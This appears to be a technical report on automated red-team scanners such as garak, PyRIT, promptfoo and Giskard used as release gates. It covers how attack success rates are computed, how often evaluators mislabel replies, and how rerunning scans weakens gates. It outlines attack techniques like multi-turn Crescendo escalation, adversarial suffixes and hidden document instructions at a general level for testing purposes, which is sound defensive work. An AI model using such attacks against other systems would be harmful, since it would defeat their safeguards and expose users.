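# Automated Red-Team Scanners as Release Gates: What Static Analysis Predicts

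## How a red-team scanner works as a release gate

An automated red-team scanner is a program that attacks a language model, or an application built on one, and counts how many of the attacks work. The name comes from security work, where a red team plays the attacker against its own side. The attacks are mostly text, such as a request for malware presented as fiction, an instruction hidden in a document that a customer-service chatbot will read, or a long, friendly conversation that gradually moves toward something the model should refuse. Some software teams now run a scanner automatically on new versions of their product and block the release if too many attacks work.

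Researchers have published little about how people behave when a red-team scanner can block a release. Static analysis tools, which look for defects in source code without running it, have been used to block releases for two decades, and many studies examine what developers do with their warnings. How much of that research applies to red-team scanners depends on how similar the two mechanisms are.

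### Pipelines, exit codes and gates

Most software teams change their product in small steps. A developer proposes a change (called a "pull request" on the code-hosting site GitHub), colleagues review it, and someone merges it into the main branch, the copy of the code used for releases. A continuous integration (CI) pipeline automatically builds, tests and checks each of these changes. A release gate is a step in the pipeline that stops the change, or the release, when a check fails.

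A release pipeline decides whether to block a release based on the tool's exit code, a whole number that every command-line program returns when it finishes. By convention, 0 means success and anything else means failure. A tool can print a page of alarming results and still let the release through if it exits with 0. According to Grafana Labs' *Verify your thresholds are CI-ready*, a guide to the load-testing tool k6, a test script with no threshold always exits with 0, which makes the gate meaningless. Grafana Labs also warns that if a team wraps the tool in a script whose last line prints "Test complete", the pipeline receives a 0 even when the test failed, because the print command succeeded.

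Static analysis gates depend on the same number. A typical finding is a variable that the program reads before anything has stored a value in it, and the tool reports it with a file name and a line number. Whether a finding blocks a merge depends almost entirely on how the team configures the gate, not on the analysis itself. Qt's *GitHub Actions Integration* describes two ways to set up a blocking gate with the Axivion Suite, a commercial static analysis product. In the first, the team turns on an option that makes the tool stop with an error code, and adds the analysis to the checks that GitHub requires before a merge. In the second, the tool posts its findings as comments on the pull request, and GitHub refuses the merge until somebody has resolved every comment. A team that does neither still gets the analysis and the report, but its gate only warns.

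### One scan from start to end

One example is garak, a free scanner that NVIDIA maintains. A team points it at a target, which can be a bare model or a whole application with its tools and guardrails (filters that check a model's inputs or outputs during use). garak then runs its probes, which are modules that each send one kind of attack. It has more than 190 probes, covering jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules), leaked data, toxic language, invented software packages and much else. Since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, garak collects five replies per prompt by default.

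An evaluator then decides, for each reply, whether the attack worked. The vocabulary varies here: garak's developers call this component a detector, PyRIT's call it a scorer and Giskard's call it a judge. In garak it returns a score, and by default a score of 0.5 or more counts as a hit, according to garak's *Scan evaluation*. (garak also has a part named "evaluator", which only applies that cut-off.)

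A 2023 example in garak's *Reading the results* tests GPT-2, an early and weak language model, with a probe that tries to provoke profanity. The probe collects 20 replies. One list of keywords, for abuse that involves animals, matches none of them, and garak prints PASS. A second list, for abuse about mental disability, matches 3 of the same 20 replies, and garak prints FAIL with a failure rate of 15%. A single bad reply is enough to trigger a FAIL. The result is still only a label in a report, because nothing has yet compared the 15% with a level that the team finds tolerable.

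That 15% is an attack success rate (ASR), the usual headline number of a scan. For a category of attack $c$,

$$\text{ASR}_c = \frac{\text{attempts in } c \text{ that the evaluator labels successful}}{\text{attempts in } c \text{ that the evaluator labels at all}}$$

A script then compares each $\text{ASR}_c$ with a threshold $t_c$ that the team has chosen. If any category exceeds its threshold, the script exits with code 1 and the pipeline blocks the release; otherwise it exits with code 0 and the release goes ahead. GPT-2 fails this scan with a threshold of 10% but passes with a threshold of 20% on the same replies.

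One choice that can change the gate's result is which attacks to count in the ASR's denominator. Some attacks never get a usable reply, because the connection times out or the provider limits the number of calls. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* computes the ASR only over attacks that yield a valid response, and garak likewise leaves out replies that it cannot score. PyRIT, Microsoft's scanner, gives each attack one of four outcomes: success, failure, undetermined or error. DefectDojo, a platform that collects findings from many security tools, files a PyRIT success as high severity, an undetermined attack as low severity for a human to review, and an error as informational, because an unfinished attack provides no evidence about the target. If 100 attacks end in 5 successes, 75 failures, 10 undetermined outcomes and 10 errors, the ASR is 5% over all attacks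 and 6.25% over only the successes and failures. A gate that blocks releases with an ASR above 6% would therefore allow the release under the first calculation and block it under the second.

The ASR also depends on whether results from different attack categories are pooled. If 10 of 1,000 attacks that hide instructions in odd encodings succeed, and 10 of 20 attempts to extract customer data succeed, the rates are 1% and 50%. The pooled rate is about 2%, so a gate that uses only that rate would pass the release. This is why the ASR should be calculated separately for each category, and why garak's reports use the worst grade within a group rather than the average.

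There is also the matter of retries. A real attacker can send the same prompt again, and garak's *Reporting* includes a measure for this called hit@k: the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts with a given prompt succeeds, averaged over prompts. It follows an estimator that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for models that write code. If a prompt got $n$ replies and $h$ of them were hits,

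$$\text{hit@}k = 1 - \binom{n-h}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If a scanner collects five replies to each of five prompts, and each prompt succeeds exactly once, the pooled ASR and hit@1 are both 20%, hit@2 is 40%, and hit@5 is 100%. A team that reads only the pooled ASR would think the model mostly resists these attacks and miss what hit@5 shows, which is that every prompt succeeded at least once.

### Where the attacks and the verdicts come from

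Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, examined four scanners by hand and found that all of them use a suite of attackers, each paired with an evaluator. The use of a language model in either role varies.

Fixed attacks come from a list written or collected beforehand. Model-generated attacks are written during the scan by an attacker model, which may have a description of the target. A text-matching evaluator searches the target's reply for particular words or patterns, while a model-based evaluator uses another language model to classify the reply, often giving it the attack and a list of requirements as well. Both kinds misjudge replies, in some cases often. Meta's CyberSecEval, one of the four scanners, used static analysis tools as part of its evaluator. It prompted the target model to write code and then ran pattern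 rules over that code.

In the 2024 versions that Brokman and colleagues tested, garak relied mainly on fixed attacks and text matching, while PyRIT used models throughout. garak now mixes fixed probes with ones that change during the run. Giskard's *Scan Vulnerabilities* lists seven attack generators in the French company's current open-source scan. Two replay public collections of prompts that a system should refuse. Another appends a tuned string of meaningless-looking characters to a harmful request. Others attack over several messages. Crescendo opens with harmless questions and moves step by step toward a harmful one, so that no single message would draw a refusal. GOAT uses an attacker model that switches tactics from turn to turn.

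PyRIT can also choose attacks based on what has already worked. PyRIT's *Adaptive Scenarios* describes how the scanner takes one harmful objective at a time. It usually picks the technique with the best record so far, but with a small preset probability it tries one at random. It stops when a technique succeeds or the attempts run out. This concentrates attempts where the target is weak, but it makes the success rate harder to interpret. If the third technique succeeds, the result could be counted as one success in three attempts or one success in one objective, and neither figure is comparable with the ASR from a fixed list of attacks.

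Model-written attacks create a more basic problem for a gate because they make each scan of the same application a different test. Giskard addresses this by generating a suite once, saving it to a file and replaying it in the pipeline. This keeps the attacks fixed, but the judge is still a model and runs afresh each time. Giskard's *Save and Version a Scan Suite* recommends generating a new suite only when the application's scope changes, when the scanner is updated, or at long intervals to widen coverage. It also recommends giving each new suite its own file name, so that a jump in the pass rate can be traced to the suite that caused it.

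### What makes a build fail

According to their documentation, the main scanners share no default limit above which they fail the build. In several cases, the team using the scanner writes the gate itself.

garak is the clearest case. A run produces a detailed log, a web page that summarises the scores and a separate log of every successful attack. Where a result rests on at least 30 replies, the log gives the ASR with a confidence interval. The web page grades each result from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), once on its absolute pass rate and once relative to other models that the developers have recently tested. What garak lacks is a switch for the gate. garak's command-line options in October 2026 include `--eval_threshold`, which sounds like one but sets the score at which a single reply counts as a hit. None of the listed options fails a run because the ASR is too high. A team that wants this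 must write a script that reads the log and returns an exit code, and must find its own threshold.

garak's developers give little encouragement to anyone hoping for a single number to put in that script. They do offer one, an aggregate between 1.0 and 5.0 that weights the most important tier of probes twice as heavily as the next. But in garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* they call reliance on it in place of the full report "a security risk - without exceptions". They add that scores change between versions of garak by design, most likely for the worse. A gate that demands 3.5 could therefore close after an upgrade of the scanner, with no change to the product. One limit for every probe fares no better, since according to garak's *FAQ* no meaningful comparison is possible between scores from different probes.

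PyRIT's developers intend its `pyrit_scan` command for use in pipelines. According to PyRIT's user guide, the command combines a scenario (what to test), a target and a configuration. In documentation from before version 1.0, the developers list an exit code of 0 for success and a non-zero code for errors. "Error" may mean only that the run itself failed, so a scan in which every attack succeeded could still return 0. A team should confirm that successful attacks produce a non-zero code before it relies on a passing result.

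Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing applications built on language models, comes closer to a ready-made gate, though mainly for ordinary quality tests. *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* includes samples with a `--fail-on-error` option, a script that exits with 1 if any test fails, and another that exits with 1 if the pass rate drops below 95%. Neither threshold is a default for red-teaming. The red-team sample has no threshold and runs daily or when someone starts it manually. The daily scan can flag problems, but it doesn't block any particular change.

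The sample scripts also differ in how they handle scans that don't run properly. Promptfoo's results file counts successes, failures and errors separately, but the stricter sample script checks only failures, so that check alone would pass a run in which every call to the model timed out. The sample script for the Hub, Giskard's paid platform, instead blocks the release when a scan collects too little data to be graded, because it exits with 1 unless the grade is A or B. Giskard's *Vulnerability Scanning* defines A as no detected vulnerabilities, B as low-severity findings only, C as some high-severity findings and D as critical ones.

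In an older Giskard sample for its open-source scan, the job failed if the scan found any vulnerability. Giskard's current guide, *Run the Scan in CI*, keeps that rule for small suites that a team has already sorted through. On a large generated suite, noise from the judge will fail some builds without any real regression, so teams often set a threshold and review the results by hand, according to Giskard. The change matters for the comparison with static analysis because a gate at 5% limits the rate of findings, instead of treating each one as a defect to fix as a gate at zero does. A developer whose change produces one more successful attack may never have to look at that attack.

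Some vendors' scanners don't block releases by default. Mindgard, which sells a scanner, documents a command that returns exit code 0 unless the team sets the `--risk-threshold` option. With that option set, the command returns a non-zero code when the flagged events for any attack type exceed the limit. The team can then decide when a bad result should stop a deployment and when it should only log a warning.

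A complete blocking gate appears in Red Hat (2026), a guide to the company's EvalHub system. Its example tests general ability rather than resistance to attack, but the gate mechanism is the same. The pipeline starts an evaluation, waits up to an hour and receives a 1 if the result misses the threshold, which fails the step and blocks the merge. (On GitHub, the block also needs a required-check setting like the one in Qt's recipe.) The evaluation starts only when someone changes the files for the model, the prompts or the evaluation's own settings, so a change to the code that gives a chatbot access to customer records would not trigger it. The thresholds can be stored in a shared collection outside the pipeline file. If the collection's owner changes a threshold, the change applies to every gate that refers to it, so a build may fail because of a rule that nobody on the developer's team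 changed.

Cost, like caution, is a reason not to make the scan a blocking check. Each attack requires at least one paid call to the target, and using models to write attacks or judge the results adds more. To keep costs predictable, Giskard's *CI/CD Integration* suggests running model-based tests only after a change reaches the main branch, not on every pull request. A scan run after the merge can still hold back a release, but by then the developer has moved on to other work, and a failing result may cover several people's changes.

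### Who owns the tools, and who uses them

Large AI companies now back three of the four main tools. NVIDIA developed garak and updates it with outside contributors (Aracan, 2026, *Red team your AI model with garak*). Red Hat has built garak into its commercial OpenShift AI platform, where customers can run garak's probes as a packaged risk assessment (Red Hat, *Test model safety with automated risk assessment*). PyRIT belongs to Microsoft. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT*, version 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026 and version 1.1.0 on 4 September, and the project has moved to Microsoft's main GitHub organisation.

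Promptfoo was a start-up until this year's change of course. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy the company, subject to the usual closing conditions, and build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents. In June OpenAI began to wind down Evals, its own testing product, and pointed users to promptfoo. The founders promised, in Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*|

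A promise was made that promptfoo would stay open source and keep supporting models from many providers. This matters because many of its users test OpenAI's models, and some test models from OpenAI's competitors. Giskard remains a separate company. When Giskard (2026) launched version 3 of its open-source library in April, the new vulnerability scan was still planned, so the scan is only months old.

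The available usage figures don't show how many teams use scanners as release gates. The closest to an independent count is Rubinlake's figure for PyRIT, taken from public package statistics, of about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to 30 September 2026. A pipeline that reinstalls the tool on every run can add a download each time, so this figure doesn't tell us how many teams use it. The other figures come from vendors. Webster and D'Angelo report that promptfoo has more than 350,000 developers in total, 130,000 of them active each month, and is used by teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. Tech.eu's *Meet the French startup fixing the guardrail gap holding enterprise AI back* (2026) lists Mistral, Google DeepMind, BNP Paribas and AXA among the users of Giskard's testing platform.

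These figures give no good estimate of how many teams run a scanner as a gate, or of how many such gates block releases. Someone who tried promptfoo once on a laptop counts as a user, as does a bank that requires every release to pass it. Giskard says teams "often" set a threshold but gives no number.

### The two gates compared

In a pipeline, a scanner gate works like a static-analysis gate. A tool produces findings, and a rule turns them into an exit code that blocks the change or lets it pass. A static-analysis warning points to a line of code, but when DefectDojo imports a garak run, it merges all hits that share a probe, a target and a detector into one finding, as DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)* explains. That finding identifies a kind of attack that works on a given system, but not which line to change.

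| | Static-analysis gate | Scanner gate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same code, tool version and settings normally give the same findings | Replies vary between runs, and so may attacks and verdicts |
| Location in the code | File and line | Usually none; a garak finding names probe, target and detector |
| Who can fix it | Usually the developer who made the change | The application team for prompts, tools and guardrails; the model's provider for the model itself |
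| Cost of a run | Computing time | Computing time plus calls to the target, and often to attacker and judge models |
| Does an opponent adapt? | Mostly no; a coding mistake does not react to the tool | Yes; attackers can change their prompts in response to a defence |

The table can be used to judge how well a prediction from static analysis applies to a red-team scanner, because the prediction is stronger when the two gates share the mechanism behind it. If developers stop reading static analysis warnings because most of them prove useless, the same should happen with a scanner whose findings are mostly useless, since that mechanism doesn't depend on source code. But if developers fix a warning quickly because it points to a line they wrote an hour ago, there is much less reason to expect them to fix a successful jailbreak as quickly, since it doesn't point to a line of code they just wrote.

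## How often scanners misjudge an attack's outcome

How useful a scanner's findings are depends largely on its evaluator, which labels each reply as a successful or failed attack. Labeling is harder than sending the attacks because a model can word a refusal or a compliant answer in many ways. Errors in the labels carry over into the attack success rate (ASR) and affect any release gate that uses it.

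### How evaluators go wrong

An evaluator that searches replies for a harmful phrase will count a refusal as a successful attack if the refusal repeats the phrase, as in "I can't help you write ransomware". It will also miss a harmful reply that uses different words. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Agentic Security*, based on their work on Inspectra, a platform that uses language models to run penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses in a system). Their red-team tool reported many successful jailbreaks, but when they read the replies, most were ordinary refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

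Brokman and colleagues collected similar mistakes in 2024. A text matcher in Giskard treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply in which the model said it was willing to make unethical content. A matcher in garak searched for "ANTI-DAN:", the name of a character that the attack asked the model to play. The model played the character but wrote the name without the colon, so garak recorded a failed attack.

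Model-based evaluators make some of the same mistakes, along with different ones. One attack asked a model for two answers to the same question, one labelled "classic" and one labelled "jailbreak". The target refused in the first and gave the requested advice in the second. PyRIT's judge mentioned the advice in its explanation but still recorded a failed attack, on the grounds that a refusal anywhere in the reply was enough. In a Giskard test, the model that wrote the judge's requirements included a way for users to report things, which made no sense for the application. The judge then marked down a plain refusal to help hack a school's computers because it didn't include a reporting mechanism.

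PyRIT began with text matching and moved to model-based judges because matching didn't scale to more complex attacks. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) reports that the new judges sometimes flagged off-topic replies as harmful and missed harmful content when it came with disclaimers and polite words. Microsoft's *Refusal Scorer* warns that PyRIT's severity judges also tend to give high scores to refusals such as "Sorry I can't help you build a bomb", usually on the grounds that the reply mentions building a bomb.

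In attacks that run over several messages, a false positive can also hide a real problem. Song explains that PyRIT ends such an attack as soon as the judge reports success. If the judge wrongly reports success at the third message, the scanner never sends the fourth, which might have worked. A developer will probably read the logged finding and dismiss it, and the log won't show any weakness that later messages might have exposed.

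### The same replies, scored twice

The most direct test of a scanner's evaluators is *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, March 2026), a study from Fujitsu Research of Europe. The researchers ran 25 of garak's attack categories (version 0.13.2) against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They scanned each model three times with up to 100 prompts per category, which produced about 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies. They set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of replies, to zero.

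Two evaluators then assessed each reply. The first was garak's own for that category, and the second was Grok-4.1, a general-purpose model from xAI, with general instructions for deciding whether an attack had succeeded. About 82% of garak's built-in evaluators use text matching or similar fixed rules, and the rest use a model. Both evaluators received the same replies, so any difference in their verdicts came from the evaluators, not the model under test.

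For each category the researchers calculated a disagreement rate. If $x_i$ is an attack prompt, $y_i$ is the reply, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are evaluators that return 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, then over $N$ replies

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{E_1(x_i,y_i)\neq E_2(x_i,y_i)\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the verdicts differ and 0 when they match. The two ASRs can differ by at most $D$. If each evaluator flags 30 replies out of 100 and they flag none of the same ones, both ASRs are 30% while $D$ is 60%. A gate would treat the two results as identical, although a developer would see two different lists of findings.

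The researchers called a category unstable if $D$ was above 5%, and 22 of the 25 categories were. In six, the evaluators disagreed on more than half of the replies. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% for the Continuation category, which tests whether a model will finish an offensive phrase, to 97% for Misleading, which tests whether it will go along with false claims.

To estimate which evaluator was right more often, Erez and colleagues had a third model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, label the replies in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Averaged over those categories, garak's evaluators matched its labels 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time. For attacks that ask for malware, garak's evaluators matched on 21% of replies and Grok on 95%. In the Misleading category, garak's evaluators matched on only 2%. Random guessing would have matched far more often,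 so noise probably doesn't explain that result. GPT-5.2 and garak's evaluators seem to have applied nearly opposite criteria for a successful attack.

garak's own evaluators did better in four categories:

| Attack category | What the attack tries to get | garak's evaluator | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSI Escape | Control codes for a terminal | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| AV Spam Scanning | Test strings that trigger virus and spam filters | 100% | 97.8% |
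| Leak Replay | Text memorised in training | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| TAP | Harmful replies, using jailbreaks refined by another model | 82.1% | 74.6% |

The first three involve specific strings, which text matching should handle well, so replacing every evaluator with a model isn't the best option. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% when the researchers replaced 17 of them, and replacing only the few worst raised it to 81.9%.

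The reliability of these accuracy figures depends on GPT-5.2, which produced the reference labels. The researchers compared its labels with human labels on 200 replies and found 93% agreement. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 labeled the attack successful and the human labeled it failed. The paper's first author produced all the human labels, using the same success criteria as the model-based evaluator. If GPT-5.2 is wrong about 7% of the time, even a perfect evaluator would match it only about 93% of the time, so Grok's 89% is close to the highest score this test can detect. Two language models may also make the same mistakes, which would inflate their agreement. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap between 72% and 89%, let alone the malware result.

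The paper reports that the ASR can vary by up to ±33% depending on the evaluator. To get this figure, the researchers took Grok's ASR in each category and drew a bar around it whose half-width was the share of replies on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. The bar shows how far the ASR could move in the worst case, if every disagreement pointed the same way. It describes the uncertainty that remains after a team has switched to the better evaluator, not the change the researchers saw when they replaced text matching with a model. Nor is 33 a hard limit. By the same rule, Grok's overall accuracy of 59.5% in the Topic category, which covers attempts to draw a model into controversial subjects, would give a bar of about ±40 points.

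### Human-labelled tests

In an earlier comparison, Brokman and colleagues labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand and checked the evaluators of garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval against those labels. All four made errors. Garak did worst, with an error rate of 37% in detecting successful attacks, and the model-based evaluators of PyRIT and Giskard were the most reliable overall. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the study used 2024 versions of the tools and its target models included GPT-4o and Llama 3. The researchers also left out replies whose outcome was ambiguous, which made the test easier than real use, where a scanner has to label those replies too.

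Microsoft now publishes newer figures for PyRIT's judges. Members of its AI red team and outside experts spent months labelling several hundred replies, and anyone can test their own judge on the same set. The measures in Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* include precision and sensitivity, which Microsoft calls recall. Precision is the share of reported successes that are real. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge reports.

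The setup that best balances precision and recall asks GPT-4o only whether the reply is a refusal, and counts everything else as a successful attack. It catches 96% of real successes, but its precision is 76%, so a team using it will spend time on false positives. Another setup asks GPT-4o directly whether the attack achieved its goal. Its precision is higher, at 89%, but it catches only 70% of real successes. The two setups have nearly the same overall accuracy, 83% and 81%, so a team can't tell from accuracy alone which kind of error its gate will tend to make.

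Small changes to a judge can also affect its accuracy. A third setup uses the same type of judge, model and temperature as the goal check, yet it catches only 55% of real successes. The difference presumably lies in the judge's instructions. For this reason, Microsoft gives every combination of instructions, model and settings its own identity and scores. The most precise of the ten setups reaches 98.9% precision, but it isn't among the five with the best balance of precision and recall, so it can catch at most about half of the real successes.

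Judges that rate severity, rather than answering yes or no, are more reliable on some subjects than others. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and Microsoft calls anything below 0.6 weak, one GPT-4o setup scores 0.85 for violent content. A similar setup scores only 0.49 for software exploits, which would matter most to a team that sells a coding assistant. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well judge better. In the Fujitsu test, GPT-4o matched the reference labels 85% of the time, and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time.

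### Why most findings can be false

An evaluator can be right most of the time and still produce mostly false findings, because when a model resists most attacks, the evaluator has many more chances to mislabel a failed attack than to spot a successful one.

A text-matching evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3 would flag 90% of the attacks that succeed and 30% of those that fail. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed (5%), the evaluator correctly flags 45 of them and wrongly flags 285 of the 950 that fail. The scanner then reports 330 successes, an ASR of 33%, but only 45 of those successes, about 14%, are real.

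These error rates come from Noumi and colleagues, who consider them roughly right for the pattern-matching evaluators that most red-team tools use by default. They also call the rates "illustrative, not measured", so the 14% is a worked example rather than the precision of any actual scanner.

Microsoft's human-labelled tests suggest that the example is plausible. Its published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 28% for the refusal check and about 8% for the goal check. They also imply that about 48% of the replies in the test set were real successes, a much higher share than a well-defended product would produce. If only 5% of attacks succeeded and the false-positive rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 76% to about 15% for the refusal check and from 89% to about 31% for the goal check. The false-positive rates may change, however. If the labelled set contains more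 difficult replies than an ordinary scan does, the judges would do better in practice.

With sensitivity $s$, false-positive rate $f$ and true success rate $r$, the reported ASR and the precision are

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{reported}} = s\,r + f\,(1-r), \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{s\,r}{s\,r + f\,(1-r)}$$

The table applies these formulas to the illustrative evaluator and to PyRIT's goal check.

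| True success rate | Reported ASR, illustrative evaluator | Share of findings that are real | Reported ASR, goal check | Share of findings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| 5% | 33% | 14% | 11% | 31% |
| 20% | 42% | 43% | 21% | 68% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 39% | 89% |

A scanner's findings become less reliable as the application improves. When a team starts with a weak application, most of the early findings are real, and the team may reasonably come to trust the scanner. After the team fixes the worst problems, most findings from the same scanner and evaluator will be false.

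If a team knows both error rates, it can rearrange the first formula and recover the true success rate:

$$r = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{reported}} - f}{s - f}$$

In the example this gives (0.33 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.05, the correct answer. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction requires good estimates of the error rates, and for a well-defended product it is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the team estimates that rate at 28% instead of 30%, the corrected figure rises from 5% to 8%. An estimate of 33% gives zero, and 35% gives a negative number, which is clearly wrong. To tell these cases apart, a team would have to label many failed attacks by hand, separately for each category because the categories differed so much in the garak test.

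The correction also doesn't identify which findings are real, so somebody still has to read them. *Override Attack Success Status* explains that users of Palo Alto Networks' commercial scanner can read the judge's reasoning and correct individual verdicts. The scanner then recalculates the risk score and records every change. This should help with false positives, but a team that wants to release has more reason to look for those than for missed successes. I therefore expect manual corrections to lower the ASR more often than they raise it.

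### Replies that the evaluator can't score

Some attack attempts never get a proper verdict. The call may fail, the model's provider may block the output, the reply may break off halfway, or the judge may return something the scanner can't read as a yes or a no. Noumi and colleagues found that PyRIT and other tools often record such attempts as failed attacks, usually without documenting it. They argue that this makes the target look safer than it is, because these problems are more common when an attack is working. A provider's filter is more likely to block a reply that contains harmful instructions than a polite refusal.

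Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 attacks succeed, and that the evaluator is perfect whenever it can give a verdict. It can't score 15 of the successes or 35 of the failures. If the scanner records all 50 unscorable replies as failed attacks, it reports an ASR of 3.5% (35 out of 1,000), when the true rate is 5%. Excluding those replies raises the reported ASR only to 3.7% (35 out of 950). A gate with a threshold of 4% would pass this release either way. We can conclude from the scores alone only that the true rate is between 3.5%, if all the unscorable attacks failed, and 8.5%, if they all succeeded.

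Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), counts unscored answers separately, which at least makes the problem visible. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example of a run with one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one verdict that the software can't read. Inspect reports 50% accuracy, based on the two scored answers, and records the other two separately. The count can still miss unscored answers when a team runs each question several times. By default, a question with one correct answer and one unscorable answer counts as fully correct, and the summary shows no unscored questions.

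Blocked replies are harder to classify. According to Microsoft, PyRIT's refusal check records a fully blocked reply as a refusal without running the judge model. That is reasonable if the same filter protects the finished product, because a real attacker would be blocked too. If the product has a weaker filter or none, the scan misses a weakness that users will be able to reach. The mistake is also hard to discover later, because DefectDojo doesn't import PyRIT attacks with the outcome "failure" and the mislabelled success never appears in the team's list of findings.

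### False alarms in static analysis

Static analysis tools have long produced many false alarms. *Mitigating False Positive Static Analysis Warnings*, a survey of 130 papers by Guo, Tan and colleagues, cites an estimate that 30% to 100% of warnings are false. The tools over-report by design, because they use a simplified model of what a program does and their developers would rather flag harmless code than miss a defect.

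These percentages are the share of *warnings* that are false, whereas the false-positive rate of 0.3 in the scanner example is the share of *failed attacks* that the evaluator flags. The comparable figure for the example is 86%, the share of its findings that are false, which is well within the range for static analysis. If the illustrative error rates are roughly right, a scanner could waste as much of a developer's time as a bad static analysis tool.

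The static analysis figures are less reliable than they look because researchers disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Some false alarms are errors in the tool's analysis of the code, but many studies also count correct warnings about things no developer would bother to fix. Kang, Aw and Lo (2022), in *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, cite earlier estimates of false alarm rates of up to 91% and examine a common shortcut for producing such numbers. Researchers run the tool on an old version of a project and on a version from some years later. They assume that a developer fixed the problem if the warning has disappeared, and they call any warning that remains a false alarm.

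The shortcut was unreliable. When Kang and colleagues compared versions four years apart instead of two, the average share of warnings that counted as worth fixing rose from 40% to 54%. For one project, Apache Derby, it rose from 10% to 66%. They also read 1,357 warnings that had disappeared. About 49% were real fixes and 13% were false alarms. They couldn't classify the other 38%, often because somebody had rewritten the code for another reason and removed the warning in the process.

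Warnings that stayed open were just as hard to interpret. The researchers looked at 11 projects whose developers keep a file of warnings for the tool to ignore. These files covered 31% of the open warnings on average, ranging from 0% to 96%. Nobody may have looked at many of the rest yet.

Bad labels had already misled researchers studying static analysis warnings. Several studies had reported that machine learning could separate useful warnings from false alarms almost perfectly. Kang and colleagues found that information about the right answers had leaked into the models' input data, and that many test cases also appeared in the training data. Fixing both problems lowered the average score on a combined measure of precision and sensitivity from 0.88 to 0.38, which is below the 0.43 scored by calling every warning useful.

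A scanner's findings are easier to check in one respect, because the log contains the reply and a reader can usually see whether it includes working malware without tracing how a program behaves. However, some real flaws may not matter to developers. If a customer-service chatbot can be talked into swearing and its developers don't intend to fix it, that finding is also a false alarm by the broader definition from static analysis. Accuracy tests of scanners don't count such cases because they measure only whether the attack achieved its goal, so they probably understate how many findings a team will regard as useless.

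Even the narrower question doesn't always have a clear answer. In the Topic category, garak's evaluator matched the reference labels on 51% of replies and Grok-4.1 matched them on 60%. Erez and colleagues suggest that when both evaluators do badly, the definition of a successful attack may be ambiguous, and the scanner's developers should refine or remove the attack.

### What a fixed threshold measures

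A gate compares its threshold $t$ with the reported ASR, but the team cares about the true success rate. The true rate at which the gate starts to block releases is

$$r^{*} = \frac{t - f}{s - f}$$

With the illustrative evaluator, a threshold of 5% blocks every release, because even a model that resists every attack gets a reported ASR of 30%. The team will probably conclude that the threshold is unrealistic and raise it. At 35%, the gate blocks releases with a true ASR above about 8%. That might be a sensible limit, but the team couldn't infer it from the 35% threshold alone.

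If the team then switches to a better evaluator, with the error rates of PyRIT's goal check, but leaves the threshold at 35%, the gate will let releases through until about 43% of attacks succeed. This almost disables the gate. A threshold is therefore only meaningful with the evaluator the team used to choose it, and a change to the judge's model or instructions is a reason to set it again.

If a gate fails whenever any one category exceeds its limit, one bad evaluator can block every release, even if the others work well.

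An imperfect evaluator can still be useful for comparing versions of a product. If its error rates stay constant, a rise in the true success rate produces a smaller rise in the reported ASR. With the illustrative rates, a 10-point rise appears as 6 points. A team could then block releases that score clearly worse than the last one without knowing the true rate.

The error rates depend on how the model writes, which can change with every new version. If a new model explains its refusals more fully and repeats the user's request in them, a text matcher will flag more refusals as successful attacks, and the gate may block a release that is no less safe. If a new model adds a disclaimer to every harmful answer, the evaluator may miss more of those answers, and the reported attack success rate may fall while the true rate stays the same or rises.

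## Why the same build can pass one run and fail the next

Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes, a scanner gate can fail a build on one run and pass it on the next. Much of this variation is sampling error. Whether it changes the result depends on how many attacks the scan makes and how close the true ASR is to the threshold.

### A gate with 100 attempts

Suppose a gate makes 100 attempts and fails at six or more successes. The team is content with a true ASR of 4% and would want to stop a release at 8%. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that the gate fails is

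$$P(X \ge 6) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{100}{k}p^k(1-p)^{100-k}$$

At 4%, the gate blocks an acceptable product about 21% of the time. At 8%, it blocks the product about 82% of the time and lets it through the other 18%.

Now suppose the team may run the scan up to three times and keep any pass.

| True ASR | Passes in one run | Passes in up to two runs | Passes in up to three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
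| 4% | 79% | 96% | 99% |
| 6% | 44% | 69% | 83% |
| 8% | 18% | 33% | 45% |
| 10% | 6% | 11% | 16% |

Rerunning almost eliminates false failures for the 4% product, but it also gives the 8% product close to an even chance of release. The 300 attempts in three runs would be plenty to tell the two products apart if the team combined the results, but keeping only the best run discards most of that information.

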